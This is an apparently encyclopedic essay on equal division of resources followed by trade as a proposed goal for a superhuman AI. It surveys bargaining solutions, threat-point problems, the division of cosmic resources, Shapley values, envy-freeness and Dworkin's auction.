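# Equal division of resources followed by trade as a specification of AI values

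## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Equal division followed by trade is a proposal about what a very capable AI should aim at when it acts for many people who want different things. Every party, whether a person or a value system, starts with an equal share of the available resources. The AI works out which trades the parties would accept and brings about the resulting outcome. Economists and political philosophers have studied equal starting shares since the late 1960s as a way to divide goods among people, but the application to AI is recent and still rough.

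Suppose a group of people could build an AI far more capable than any human, and could make it reliably pursue whatever goal they wrote down. They would still have to choose the goal. If they wrote down their own values, they would impose those values on everyone else. If they told the AI to do whatever anyone asked, it would receive contradictory orders. A bare majority vote could leave forty-nine per cent of humanity with nothing. People also disagree about much more than how to run their own lives. Some want wild places left alone, some want as many happy people as possible to exist, and some want the world to honour God. An AI able to settle other solar systems would have to decide whether to use each one, and for what.

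### Coherent extrapolated volition

Part of the conflict comes from ignorance, which a well-known early proposal is meant to remove. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on making superhuman AI safe, starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands Fred box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". A person's idealized values are what they would want with more knowledge and reflection, and the AI acts where the idealized values of many people agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of people's preferences as well as on numbers, so a weak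 and confused preference of 60% of humanity can lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It also takes less agreement to stop something than to steer the world towards one particular future. Where people's idealized values diverge, the AI leaves options open, and if those values are too chaotic overall, it stops and calls a programmer.

That leaves a gap wherever well-informed people go on disagreeing. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses pizza as an example. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still differ over pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. Not interfering works for pizza because one person's topping doesn't affect anyone else, but if some people want a galaxy filled with life and others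 want it left wild, not interfering gives the second group what it wants. A commenter on the Arbital entry added that having far more resources may end the conflict for people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also have preferences about the world at large, and satisfying any of those takes resources.

The size of the gap depends on how far reflection would make people's moral views converge. The essay *Convergence and Compromise* notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts, as when two people differ over legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. It still predicts only very limited convergence. If that is right, the AI needs a rule for the disagreements that remain.

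### Hypothetical bargaining

The usual formal answer is hypothetical bargaining, in which the AI calculates the deal that the parties would strike, or ought to strike, and carries it out. The calculation needs a utility function for each party, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the party values it. In the standard construction, the numbers also reflect attitudes to risk. If a party is indifferent between one outcome for certain and a coin flip between two others, the certain outcome gets the average of the other two numbers. Preferences determine everything about such a function except its zero and its unit, so multiplying all of one person's numbers by a hundred doesn't change what that person wants. For the same reason, a 5 for one person and a 3 for another don't show that the first person cares more.

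Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that such functions capture human values. People often cannot rank two options, they construct preferences from reasons, and some of their values may have no common measure. The objection applies to any scheme that computes outcomes from values, including equal division and trade. It is somewhat weaker against trade, because the AI can find a swap that both parties would accept by knowing only which of two bundles each prefers.

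Given a utility function for each of $n$ parties, every outcome corresponds to a point $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ in utility space, and the points for outcomes that the AI could bring about form a feasible set $S$. This representation omits the resources themselves, so two very different divisions of the world correspond to the same point if they give everyone the same utilities.

A point $u$ in $S$ is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, that is, if no $v$ in $S$ has $v_i \ge u_i$ for every party and $v_j > u_j$ for at least one. Efficiency is a weak demand. Giving everything to a single greedy person usually meets it. Bargaining theory narrows the choice by adding a threat point $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$, the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. (Other names for it are the disagreement point and the default point.)

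John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should settle on the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains over the threat point:

$$u^{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_{u \in S,\; u \ge d} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i)$$

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky offered a different rule in 1975. Let $m_i$ be the most that party $i$ could get in any feasible outcome that leaves nobody below the threat point. Their solution gives every party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be:

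$$u^{\text{KS}} = d + t^*(m - d), \qquad t^* = \max\{\, t : d + t(m-d) \in S \,\}$$

For example, suppose Ana and Ben are dividing one unit of land, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Ana's utility is the amount of land she holds. Ben's utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 as his share grows to a quarter of a unit, and he has no use for more. The Nash solution gives Ben a quarter and Ana three quarters. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ben a fifth and Ana four fifths, so that each gets 80% of their maximum possible utility. The main attraction of both rules is that they don't require comparing one person's utilities with another's, so multiplying Ben's utilities by a hundred would change neither division.

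*Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining solution because fairness generally reduces total benefit, and to Nash's because a product of utilities has no meaning of its own.

### Why the threat point is hard to choose

Both formulas measure gains from $d$, so a change in $d$ changes the answer. If Ana and Ben both value land evenly and both start from nothing, each rule splits the land in half. If Ana could keep half of it without an agreement while Ben would get none, each rule gives her three quarters.

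In an ordinary trade, the threat point, meaning the outcome if no deal is reached, is obviously that everyone keeps what they brought. Humanity has no equally obvious threat point when deciding what to do with a superhuman AI, and all the candidates have problems.

One candidate for the threat point is catastrophe, where nobody builds a safe AI without agreement and everyone dies. This choice rewards people who don't mind dying, though it looks impartial because everyone dies regardless of wealth or military power. Suppose Ana values survival itself as much as owning all the land, so that her gain over the threat point is $1 + a$ when she holds a share $a$ of the land. Ben cares only about his own share $b$, and is indifferent between extinction and surviving with no land. Nash's rule maximizes $(1 + a)\,b$ subject to $a + b = 1$, which gives $b = 1$, so Ben gets all the land. Under Kalai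 and Smorodinsky's rule he gets two thirds.

Another candidate for the default is whatever each party could secure by its own strength. This makes the permanent settlement reflect present power, which some people think it should. In *Gains from trade*, a galactic republic meets a slug that may own one leaf, and a rule that weighs the two equally would give the slug a sizeable fraction of a galaxy's output. The republic would never accept that rule. But if strength sets the default, every party has a reason to arm itself and to make the absence of a deal worse for the others. Ideally, a rule would count offers and disregard threats, but as the post observes, a threat worsens the default and an offer improves it, so telling them apart already requires a default. The post assumes that one exists.

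One possible baseline for bargaining is a lottery, in which each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator and the parties negotiate from the expected result. Nick Bostrom used this baseline in his parliamentary model, in which delegates for rival moral theories negotiate. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital entry in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals to give an AI, with finding a flaw in it. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everybody else, and suppose hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. Under the lottery an ordinary person can expect at best $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$, slightly worse than nothing. Such a person would be better off letting the 1% use all the resources, so long as they hurt no one. The 1% could therefore take everything without making any strategic threats. Yudkowsky accepted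 the objection as reason enough to reject the baseline. Cederborg returned to it in 2024, in the discussion under *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024), an essay by a writer who goes by Roko, and remarked that the flaw had gone unnoticed for a long time. This is perhaps the most worrying part, because the lottery sounds fair and careful people believed in it.

### Fixing shares instead

Equal division with trade starts from things rather than from utilities. It has three steps.

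1. Fix the shares. Decide who the parties are and credit each with an equal share of the resources.
2. Work out the exchanges. Find the trades that the parties would accept, given their idealized values.
3. Realize the result. The AI brings about the state of the world in which those trades have taken place.

Suppose two parties divide ten nearby star systems and ten distant ones. The first wants to live among friends and values a nearby system three times as highly as a distant one. The second wants happy people to exist, no matter where, and values a distant system three times as highly as a nearby one because the distant systems are larger. Equal division gives each party five of each kind, worth $5 \times 3 + 5 \times 1 = 20$ on its own scale. If they then trade so that the first holds all the nearby systems and the second holds all the distant ones, each has 30. Reaching this outcome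 doesn't require predicting what would happen in a war between them or comparing their two scales.

The cruel 1% from the lottery would hold 1% of the resources here, however intense their wishes. (Whether they may use that 1% to hurt people is a separate and serious difficulty.)

The outcome depends on the exchange step as well as on equal shares. In a comment on *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, took equal holdings as the default point, with Alice and Bob each owning one unit of the same resource. Alice values every unit equally, while Bob's utility rises only slowly after his first unit and stops rising at 1.9 units. The post's rule rescales each person's utilities by how much that person would gain from complete control over the other, then maximizes the sum. Bob would gain so little that the rule multiplies his utilities by ten and gives him 1.9 of the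 two units. Under voluntary exchange, each would have kept one unit, because with only one kind of good any transfer to Bob is a loss to Alice.

Equal shares also don't depend on how much each person benefits from a resource. *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021) gives the example of a divisible good worth 1 to one person and 99 to another. Maximizing total utility would give all of it to the second person. Maximizing the utility of the worse-off person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, would give 99% of it to the first. Equal incomes give each person half, for utilities of 0.5 and 49.5. A defender of equal division has to hold that this is the right answer, or at least an acceptable one, and that being hard to please doesn't entitle a person to a larger share.

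In the version that concerns AI values, the AI predicts the trades from the parties' values and produces the end state directly, without handing out shares. A society could instead give people real ownership of their shares and let them trade, which would involve errors, changes of mind and hard bargaining.

### Where the idea comes from

The economic work began with Duncan Foley in the late 1960s and Hal Varian in the 1970s, who asked when a division of goods leaves nobody preferring another person's bundle to their own. Varian's answer was a market in which everyone has the same income. In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that justice requires equal resources rather than equal welfare, and imagined an auction in which all bidders have the same purchasing power.

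More recently, the resources of space have made the question seem more practical. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers agreements in which the United States and China would fix their shares of future resources before either knows which would otherwise come out ahead. Such agreements would not have to give people equal shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that when more people share power, they stand to gain more from trade and are more likely to fund shared goals together, which is a reason to spread control widely.

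For AI, the idea has only been sketched in forum posts, comments and essays, and there seems to be no canonical paper. The commenter on the Arbital entry raised it by imagining someone who wakes up as dictator of the world and wants not to be a jerk. That person might divide everything equally among the living or leave holdings as they are, and people could justifiably object to either. In Roko's essay, an AI builds each person a separate utopia based on that person's extrapolated wishes. In the discussion below it, Roko argues that most human conflict can become a much easier negotiation over who gets how much money or general-purpose resources, but admits that the rest could get messy.

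The closest proposal in the research literature is in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets in which AI assistants act for their users. It suggests giving the assistants equal starting endowments and letting them bid in a Dworkin-style auction for shared resources such as computing power and access to proprietary datasets, so that a user with a weaker assistant doesn't begin with less to spend. This would be actual trade among many AI systems, and it would not cover distant galaxies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably prefer it to the three-step proposal, since they reject the idea of a single powerful AI serving humanity's combined preferences and favour many systems, each bound by norms negotiated by the people affected.

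## What is divided, and among whom

The example of the twenty star systems specified the two parties and how much each valued each system. A real division of the future would need an inventory, a unit of measurement and a list of who counts, and each of these choices changes what an equal share is.

### The resources

Most of the matter that people could ever use lies far outside the Solar System. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) studied the physical limits on what a spacefaring civilization could achieve. Because space is expanding, about 95% of the galaxies we can observe are already beyond our influence. The part of space we could still influence, called the affectable universe, holds about 20 billion galaxies and at least $10^{21}$ stars. Divided equally among ten billion people, that is about two galaxies each, or at least a hundred billion stars.

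Galaxies differ in value. The affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, according to Ord's *The precipice* (2020). For humanity as a whole that is a small loss, roughly four galaxies a year, but a person whose share is two galaxies at the edge could lose both by starting late. Distance also makes a galaxy less useful for trade. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Earl runs hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) for two million years as his side of a deal with Andy before learning that Andy has cheated. By then Andy has had two million years of benefit, and the news may take even longer to reach his other possible trading partners. Dividing by mass instead doesn't help much, because a tonne of hydrogen can fuel a star and a tonne of iron can't.

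Usable energy looks like a fairer unit because nearly every project needs it, but what a joule can do may depend on when it is used. Computers sometimes have to erase information, for instance to correct errors. Landauer's principle puts the minimum energy for erasing one bit at $kT \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The universe is getting colder, so Anders Sandberg and colleagues argued that a civilization could erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits if it saved its energy for the far future. If they are right, two parties with the same number of joules could end up with very unequal shares because one was willing to wait.

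Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject that conclusion. They argue that the resource a civilization uses up is negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. A store of matter with entropy $S$, whose maximum at the same energy is $S_{\max}$, can absorb the waste from $(S_{\max} - S)/\ln 2$ bit erasures (with entropy in units where $k = 1$). One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature, and therefore on any date. Waiting helps only once the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every imbalance within it. After that, the number of possible erasures grows roughly in proportion to $1/T$ as the sky's temperature $T$ falls. They add that their model omits much of cosmology, which could undermine both sides of the dispute.

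Hanson had made the basic point to Wei Dai by email more than twenty years earlier. Dai (1997), in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, replied that the negentropy a person can extract from a source is at most $F/T$, where $F$ is the person's free energy (the part of their energy that can do work) and $T$ is the temperature of the source. So a person with a source 3 degrees above absolute zero can extract a hundred times as much as someone with the same free energy and a source 300 degrees above it. Both agreed that negentropy is what ultimately matters. It is probably the best single unit for dividing the far future, but few people would recognize it as what they want.

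Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested sharing computing time instead. TechSpot reported his idea of "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Moneywise described a version that divides tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. If AI produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion would go to the ordinary market and 8 quintillion would be divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, who could each use, sell or pool a billion tokens. (Altman said a trillion, which doesn't fit his own figures.) Nobody can store this year's computing time for later, and its value depends on how good this year's models are. But an annual division can include everyone alive that year, which a single division of the galaxies can't.

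### Identical bundles, equal budgets, equal market value

Since parties disagree about how much distance and date matter, "the same share" is ambiguous. It can mean the same fraction of everything, which taken literally would give each of ten billion people about five stars in each of the 20 billion galaxies. It can mean an equal budget that each party spends as it likes at common prices. Or it can mean a collection that would sell for as much as anyone else's, even if the contents differ.

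The star systems show how much the results of these rules can differ. Identical bundles of five nearby and five distant systems are worth 20 to each party, since each values a system of its preferred kind at 3 and one of the other kind at 1. With equal budgets, both kinds sell at the same price because the parties' demands mirror each other, and each party buys the ten systems it prefers, which are worth 30 to it. But at that price, the ten nearby systems and the ten distant ones have the same market value. An AI could therefore divide the systems equally by market value while giving each party the ten it likes less, which are worth only 10 to it.

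If the parties can trade at the common prices, all three rules lead to 30 each. Hard bargaining can produce other outcomes. If they start with identical bundles, the party that likes nearby systems could at most get all of them plus three and a third distant ones, leaving the other at 20, no better off than it began. If they start with the mismatched division, it could at most get all the nearby systems plus six and two thirds distant ones, leaving the other at 10. Which starting point is fair therefore depends partly on how the exchange works. Market value also depends on who is buying, so if today's rich set the prices, their tastes determine which collections count as equal.

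Another choice is whether people may sell their shares. In the epilogue to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, people hold tradable claims to galaxies. Some buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent ownership of space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) objects that a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy as one, and so could support about a thousand times as many years of life. It compares tradable claims with the privatization of state companies after the end of the Soviet Union, when ordinary Russians received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It proposes forbidding transfers, as many countries forbid the sale of organs.

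Forbidding transfers would protect equality but prevent trades that benefit both sides. In the star-system example, both parties would stay at 20 when they could each have 30. If trade is allowed, equality is still partly protected, because an AI that works from idealized values wouldn't let people sell their shares cheaply out of ignorance. But some people might knowingly prefer a mansion now to a galaxy later. And if the AI divides only the new resources equally, rich people could use their existing fortunes to buy other people's shares.

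### Shares that are worth more when pooled

Wei Dai's black-hole example drops the assumption, used so far, that twice as much of a resource is worth twice as much to its owner. Every useful activity produces entropy, which a civilization has to put somewhere. A black hole is an excellent place for it because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. Dai imagined a civilization whose members own masses $m_1, \dots, m_n$. If they all eventually put their matter into one common black hole, they can produce at most $(m_1 + \dots + m_n)^2$ bits of entropy over their whole history, which limits how much they can do.

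Suppose Alice owns 3 units of mass and Bob owns 2. Separately, Alice has a budget of 9 and Bob has 4, for a total of 13. Together they have 25. How should they divide the 25, given that neither could have produced the extra 12 alone?

Cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory about groups that can make binding agreements, offers the Shapley value as an answer. It gives each person the average of what they add to the total, taken over every order in which people could join. Let $v(C)$ be what a group $C$ can produce by itself, and let $P_i$ be the people who joined before person $i$. Then

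$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \,\big]$$

With two people there are only two orders:

| Order of joining | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 9 | 16 |
| Bob, then Alice | 21 | 4 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

Whoever joins last seems to have made most of the value, and averaging over the orders in which people could join removes that advantage. The result also has a symmetry that the literature calls equal impact, meaning that each person would lose the same amount if the other left. Without Bob, Alice would fall from 15 to 9, and without Alice, Bob would fall from 10 to 4, so each would lose 6.

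Alice owns three fifths of the mass and gets three fifths of the budget, so here the Shapley value matches proportional division. The square of the total mass expands into a term $m_i^2$ for each person and a term $2 m_i m_j$ for each pair. The pair's term appears when the later of the two joins, and each joins later in half of the orders, so they split it evenly. Person $i$ therefore gets $m_i^2$ plus $m_i m_j$ for every other person $j$, which adds up to $m_i$ times the total mass and so is proportional to $m_i$.

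Proportional division and the Shapley value agree here because the budget grows with the square of the mass. If it grew with the cube, Alice and Bob would have 125 together, which proportional division would split 75 and 50 and the Shapley value 72 and 53. A commenter on Dai's example worked out that the two rules agree for every pair of holdings only when the total has the form $c_1 x + c_2 x^2$.

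Where the rules disagree, neither is obviously fairer. The Shapley value is the only rule that always hands out the whole total, gives equal amounts to interchangeable people, gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing, and gives the same answer for two combined problems as for the two taken separately. Dai found the last of these conditions less convincing than the others. He also noticed that people can exploit the Shapley value by moving their holdings around. In the cubic case, if Alice puts half her mass in the name of a friend, Eve, who had none, Alice and Eve together get 76.5 instead of 72, and Bob drops from 53 to 48.5. Proportional division can't be exploited this way.

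With equal holdings the disagreement disappears, since any rule that treats interchangeable people alike will give them equal amounts. But the example makes what people own matter much more. If ten billion people each hold the same mass and each builds a private black hole, they get a ten-billionth of what they could have had from a common one. Almost all the value of a share would come from the agreement to pool, so an AI that handed out separate pieces of matter without arranging the pooling would waste nearly all of it. It might make more sense to give each person a stake in the common hole, as one commenter suggested when he compared it to a publicly traded company.

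At least in this example, no group would gain by leaving the agreement. A group with total mass $s$ in a civilization of mass $M$ gets $s^2$ if it leaves and $sM$ if it stays. Dai cautioned that some kinds of universe may offer better places to put entropy than black holes, and that what people get from using up negentropy may not be proportional to the amount. He also asked why individuals should own matter at all, since our sense of a fair division would change drastically if they didn't.

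### The people who hold shares

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, compared four ways to divide resources after a good outcome from advanced AI. He thinks the best policy at that point would be to ask the AI, but that people should think about the question now because their expectations affect their behavior beforehand. Someone who expects to keep whatever they control will spend effort on controlling AI systems rather than on making them safe.

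That is one of his two objections to dividing the future in proportion to what people already own, or to the power they could bring to a fight. The other is that the outcome would be a moral catastrophe if the winners did nothing good with their winnings. Another option is to let the AI use everything in whatever way produces the most value, with no special regard for people who are already alive. Hubinger finds this close to ideal, but he admits that it rewards nobody for good behaviour now and that living people might refuse to agree to it. A commenter pointed out that they would have good reason to refuse, because an AI with no special regard for existing people might find a better use for the atoms in their bodies.

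Hubinger also considers rewarding people according to how much good they turn out to have done, which he thinks gives the best incentives. The same commenter disagreed, with a pair of gambles. In one, you have a 10% chance of saving the world yourself and everyone dies otherwise. In the other, somebody else has a 15% chance of saving it. A selfish person who expects a reward for being the saviour picks the first gamble, which is worse for everyone else. Hubinger favours some mixture of rewarding past good deeds and letting the AI maximize value. The last of his four options is equal division among all living humans, which he rejects for three reasons:

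- It would make present people oligarchs over everyone born later.
- It would lock in present values.
- It would give people a reason to spread their ideals as widely as possible before the division, and to create as many people as possible who share them.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, defended equal division. She sees nothing wrong with present people arranging the future to suit themselves, since having values means pursuing what you value. Anyone who wants the future to go well for the largest number of beings can use their own share for that. She argued that demanding she contribute too is a refusal to cooperate, and invites her to refuse in return. She also thought that advanced AI would arrive too soon for a race to multiply supporters to matter much, and that people could agree not to race if it did matter.

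Her argument about time holds for births, but persuading adults is much faster than raising children. Using idealized values should weaken the incentive to persuade, because a conversion that wouldn't survive more knowledge and reflection gains the persuader nothing. It doesn't weaken the incentive to have more children who really share your values.

One reply to Kosoy appealed to the veil of ignorance, the idea that a fair rule is one you would choose without knowing which person you will be. Someone who didn't know whether they would be born early or late wouldn't give everything to the early people. Kosoy declined to reason this way. Later people may differ systematically from present ones, for example because they have modified themselves, so she saw no reason to treat their position as one she might have occupied. She also argued that if there is a valid argument for giving future people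 more weight, a superintelligent AI acting for her would find it and act on it, so she needn't commit to it in advance. She was more open to creating people who exist early on in other possible histories and giving them resources.

That last argument fits the proposal well because it counts claims on behalf of future people as part of a party's idealized values. It won't satisfy people who think that future people have claims of their own, whether or not present people would recognize them on reflection. Providing for future people out of your own share also assumes that the share is rightfully yours, which Hubinger denies in the first objection. Kosoy's rule has a separate, practical problem with goals that many people share. Forethought argues that everyone can be better off if all contribute to such goals than if each person uses their share for private wants.

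One participant in the discussion suggested a compromise in which every being whose interests matter morally would start with one unit of influence, but anyone who took a reckless gamble with the world would lose some or all of it. If your action destroyed the world in two thirds of possible histories, you would keep a third of a unit. The objection was that recklessness usually comes from being wrong about how the world works rather than from bad luck. A plan that you give a 20% chance of success might succeed in nearly all histories or fail in nearly all of them. The gamblers who survive to collect their shares would mostly be those whose plans worked in nearly all histories, so they would lose almost nothing.

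### Future people and animals

When only living humans are parties, people born later get something only if a party gives it to them. Parents would presumably provide for their children, and a party that wants many happy people to exist can create them with its own resources. If every future person also got an equal share, the size of each share would depend on how many people the parties created. Suppose one party out of ten billion fills its two galaxies with $10^{15}$ people. If the AI then divided everything again equally among all people, those people would hold about 99.999% of it, and everyone who had chosen a small family would have almost nothing.

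A compromise is to divide only some resources now. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes allocating the space within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. It credits *AI 2040* with the similar idea of handing out a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, a third tenth after a thousand, and the rest at later dates. This gives later generations a say, but it also gives everyone centuries in which to multiply, so Kosoy's reason for not worrying about population growth no longer applies. A commenter pointed out that people could clone themselves to win later rounds. The reply was that a person's clones could count as one party, and that forcing other offspring to share one's values would violate their rights. Large families whose children willingly agree with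 their parents would still have an advantage.

Animals are an even harder case. An AI could give each animal a share and try to work out what the animal would want, but it is unclear what a hen would want with more knowledge and reflection, and dividing by head would give nearly everything to insects. If animals hold no shares, their welfare depends on people who do. Many people care about animal welfare for moral reasons, and ending factory farming is one of Forethought's examples of a goal that people might fund together. If 1% of humanity devoted its whole share to animals, 200 million galaxies would go to them. But this would not help an animal in somebody else's galaxy unless the owner accepted payment to treat it well or a general rule protected it.

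Such a rule would have to specify what it forbids. The space supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that fixing the exact bounds of torture and slavery might take considerable reflection by a very advanced AI, and it lists what exactly counts as a negative experience as an open question.

How much the parties would leave for others depends on how quickly their own wants are satisfied. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects his selfish desires to be met almost immediately, leaving the rest of space's resources for the welfare of other minds. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* agrees about luxuries, since extra floor space in a mansion quickly loses its appeal, but doubts this is true of years of life, which grow almost in proportion to the resources a person controls. Someone who wants to live for as long as physics allows would never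 have anything to spare. The prospects of every being without a share depend on which attitude people would hold after reflection, and nobody has good evidence about that.

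## Envy-freeness and Dworkin's auction

When parties start with equal shares and trade voluntarily, nobody ends up with something they like less than an equal share of everything, because anyone can refuse to trade. But two parties with identical values can still fare very differently. The standard test for such differences is envy-freeness, which Foley introduced in 1967.

Write $x_i$ for the share of party $i$ and $u_i$ for its utility function. A division is envy-free if

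$$u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(x_j) \quad \text{for all parties } i \text{ and } j.$$

The same function $u_i$ appears on both sides of the envy-freeness condition, so Ana compares what her share is worth to her with what Ben's share would be worth to her. How much Ben enjoys his share doesn't matter. The AI therefore only has to know how each party ranks the shares, and never has to compare Ana's welfare with Ben's.

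The name is a little unfortunate, because the test has nothing to do with resentment. A saint envies her neighbour in this sense if she could do more good with his galaxy than with her own, while a bitter man who has no use for anything his neighbours own doesn't envy them. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007), a long survey of this literature, mentions drier alternatives such as "permutation-proof" but keeps the usual word.

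Identical shares are always envy-free, but they can be inefficient. Divisions that are both envy-free and efficient exist whenever goods are divisible, everyone prefers more to less, and preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

### Proportionality, equal welfare and egalitarian equivalence

A division among $n$ parties is proportional if each party values its own share at no less than $1/n$ of the value it places on the whole. Suppose three people divide three planets, and Ana values the planets at 4, 8 and 0. If she gets the first, she has exactly a third of the total by her own valuation. But the second planet is worth twice as much to her, so she envies whoever gets it. A division can therefore be proportional without being envy-free. With two people whose values add up across planets, a proportional division is also envy-free,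 because if Ana's share is worth at least half of the whole to her, the other share can't be worth more than half.

If the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts and nothing is left over, an envy-free division is always proportional. Ana thinks none of the $n$ shares is better than hers, so hers must be worth at least the average, which is $1/n$ of the total. This can fail for goods that are useful only in combination. Suppose there are ten nearby and ten distant star systems. Ana needs them in pairs, one of each kind, and Ben wants only distant ones. An AI gives Ana all the nearby systems and Ben all the distant ones. Ben has everything he wants, and Ana doesn't envy him because his share contains no pairs either. The division is also efficient, since Ana can gain only if Ben gives up distant systems, which would make him worse off. Yet Ana has nothing she can use, whereas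 equal shares would have given her five pairs. Trade from equal shares rules this out, because Ana would refuse to swap her five distant systems for Ben's five nearby ones.

Equal welfare, which the literature on fair division often calls equitability, compares one party's utility with another's. Suppose Ana values two planets at 40 and 60, and Ben values them at 60 and 40. If Ana gets the first and Ben the second, their welfare is equal at 40, but each would rather have the other's planet. In the earlier example of a good worth 1 to one person and 99 to another, an even split causes no envy but leaves their welfare very unequal.

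In 1978 Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed egalitarian equivalence. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single reference bundle that each party considers exactly as good as its own share. Suppose there are eight nearby and four distant systems. Ana wants only nearby ones and gets three. Ben wants only distant ones and gets three. Cleo values all systems equally and gets the remaining five nearby and one distant. Each considers their share exactly as good as a bundle of three nearby and three distant systems, so the division is egalitarian-equivalent. It is also efficient. But Ana would rather have Cleo's five nearby systems than her own three.

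Some critics object that the reference bundle is hypothetical. Here nobody could hand out three such bundles, since that would take nine nearby systems. Thomson thinks this objection is weak, because theories of bargaining and social choice often judge an outcome by comparing it with imaginary ones. He is more concerned that in some economies every efficient and egalitarian-equivalent division gives one person at least as much of everything as another, and more of something. In its favour, the criterion is compatible with efficiency even when preferences aren't convex.

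### The desert-island auction

Dworkin called envy-freeness the envy test. His two-part 1981 article "What Is Equality?" describes an auction that meets this test, held among people shipwrecked on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything and that they should divide the island equally.

Giving everyone an identical pile of resources doesn't work, partly because some things, such as milking cows, can't always be divided evenly. Dworkin also saw a deeper problem. Suppose the person dividing the island's resources could trade them all for plovers' eggs and old claret, and then gave everyone the same amount of each. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but someone who hates eggs and claret could fairly complain that the choice of goods favoured other people's tastes. Similarly, an AI could turn every star system into identical holiday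 resorts, which would pass the envy test but be useless to anyone who wanted wilderness.

His solution is an auction:

1. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells, which are good for nothing except bidding.
2. The auctioneer lists every item on the island as a separate lot. Anyone who wants only part of an item, such as a strip of a beach, can have that part listed as its own lot.
3. The auctioneer proposes a price for each lot, and people say what they would buy.
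4. If some lot has no buyer or several, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again. People can also change their bids or ask for new lots.
5. When every lot has exactly one buyer and nobody wants another round, people pay and take their goods.

The outcome is envy-free because everyone had the same number of clamshells and faced the same prices. If Ana had preferred Ben's bundle to hers, she could have bought it. Nobody can complain about the lots either, since everyone had the same power to shape them. The clamshell price of a lot reflects how much other people wanted it. Course notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) point out that, on Dworkin's view, an equal share can't be defined apart from a system of market exchange. This is surprising because people usually blame markets for inequality.

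After the auction, some people will work harder than others, and some will fall ill. Dworkin applied the envy test to whole lives, so someone who covets a neighbour's wealth has no complaint unless she would also take on the neighbour's work. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) repeats his formula that shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", meaning that choices may lead to inequality but differences in talent and health shouldn't. An auction of land and cows can't equalize health, so Dworkin added a hypothetical insurance market. The philosopher Matthew Clayton describes the envy test as covering impersonal resources, and the insurance as reducing inequalities in personal ones such as health.

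Pazner and Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people differ in what their labour can produce, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free. This problem matters less for dividing distant galaxies, because nobody made them and an AI would develop them without human labour.

### Values that need a lot of resources

The main view Dworkin argued against was equality of welfare. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, quotes Dworkin's definition of it as a scheme that transfers resources between people until no further transfer would leave them more equal in welfare. Dworkin's best-known objection to it concerns Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes. Once Louis can't be happy without fine wine, equality of welfare requires others to give up some of their resources to pay for it.

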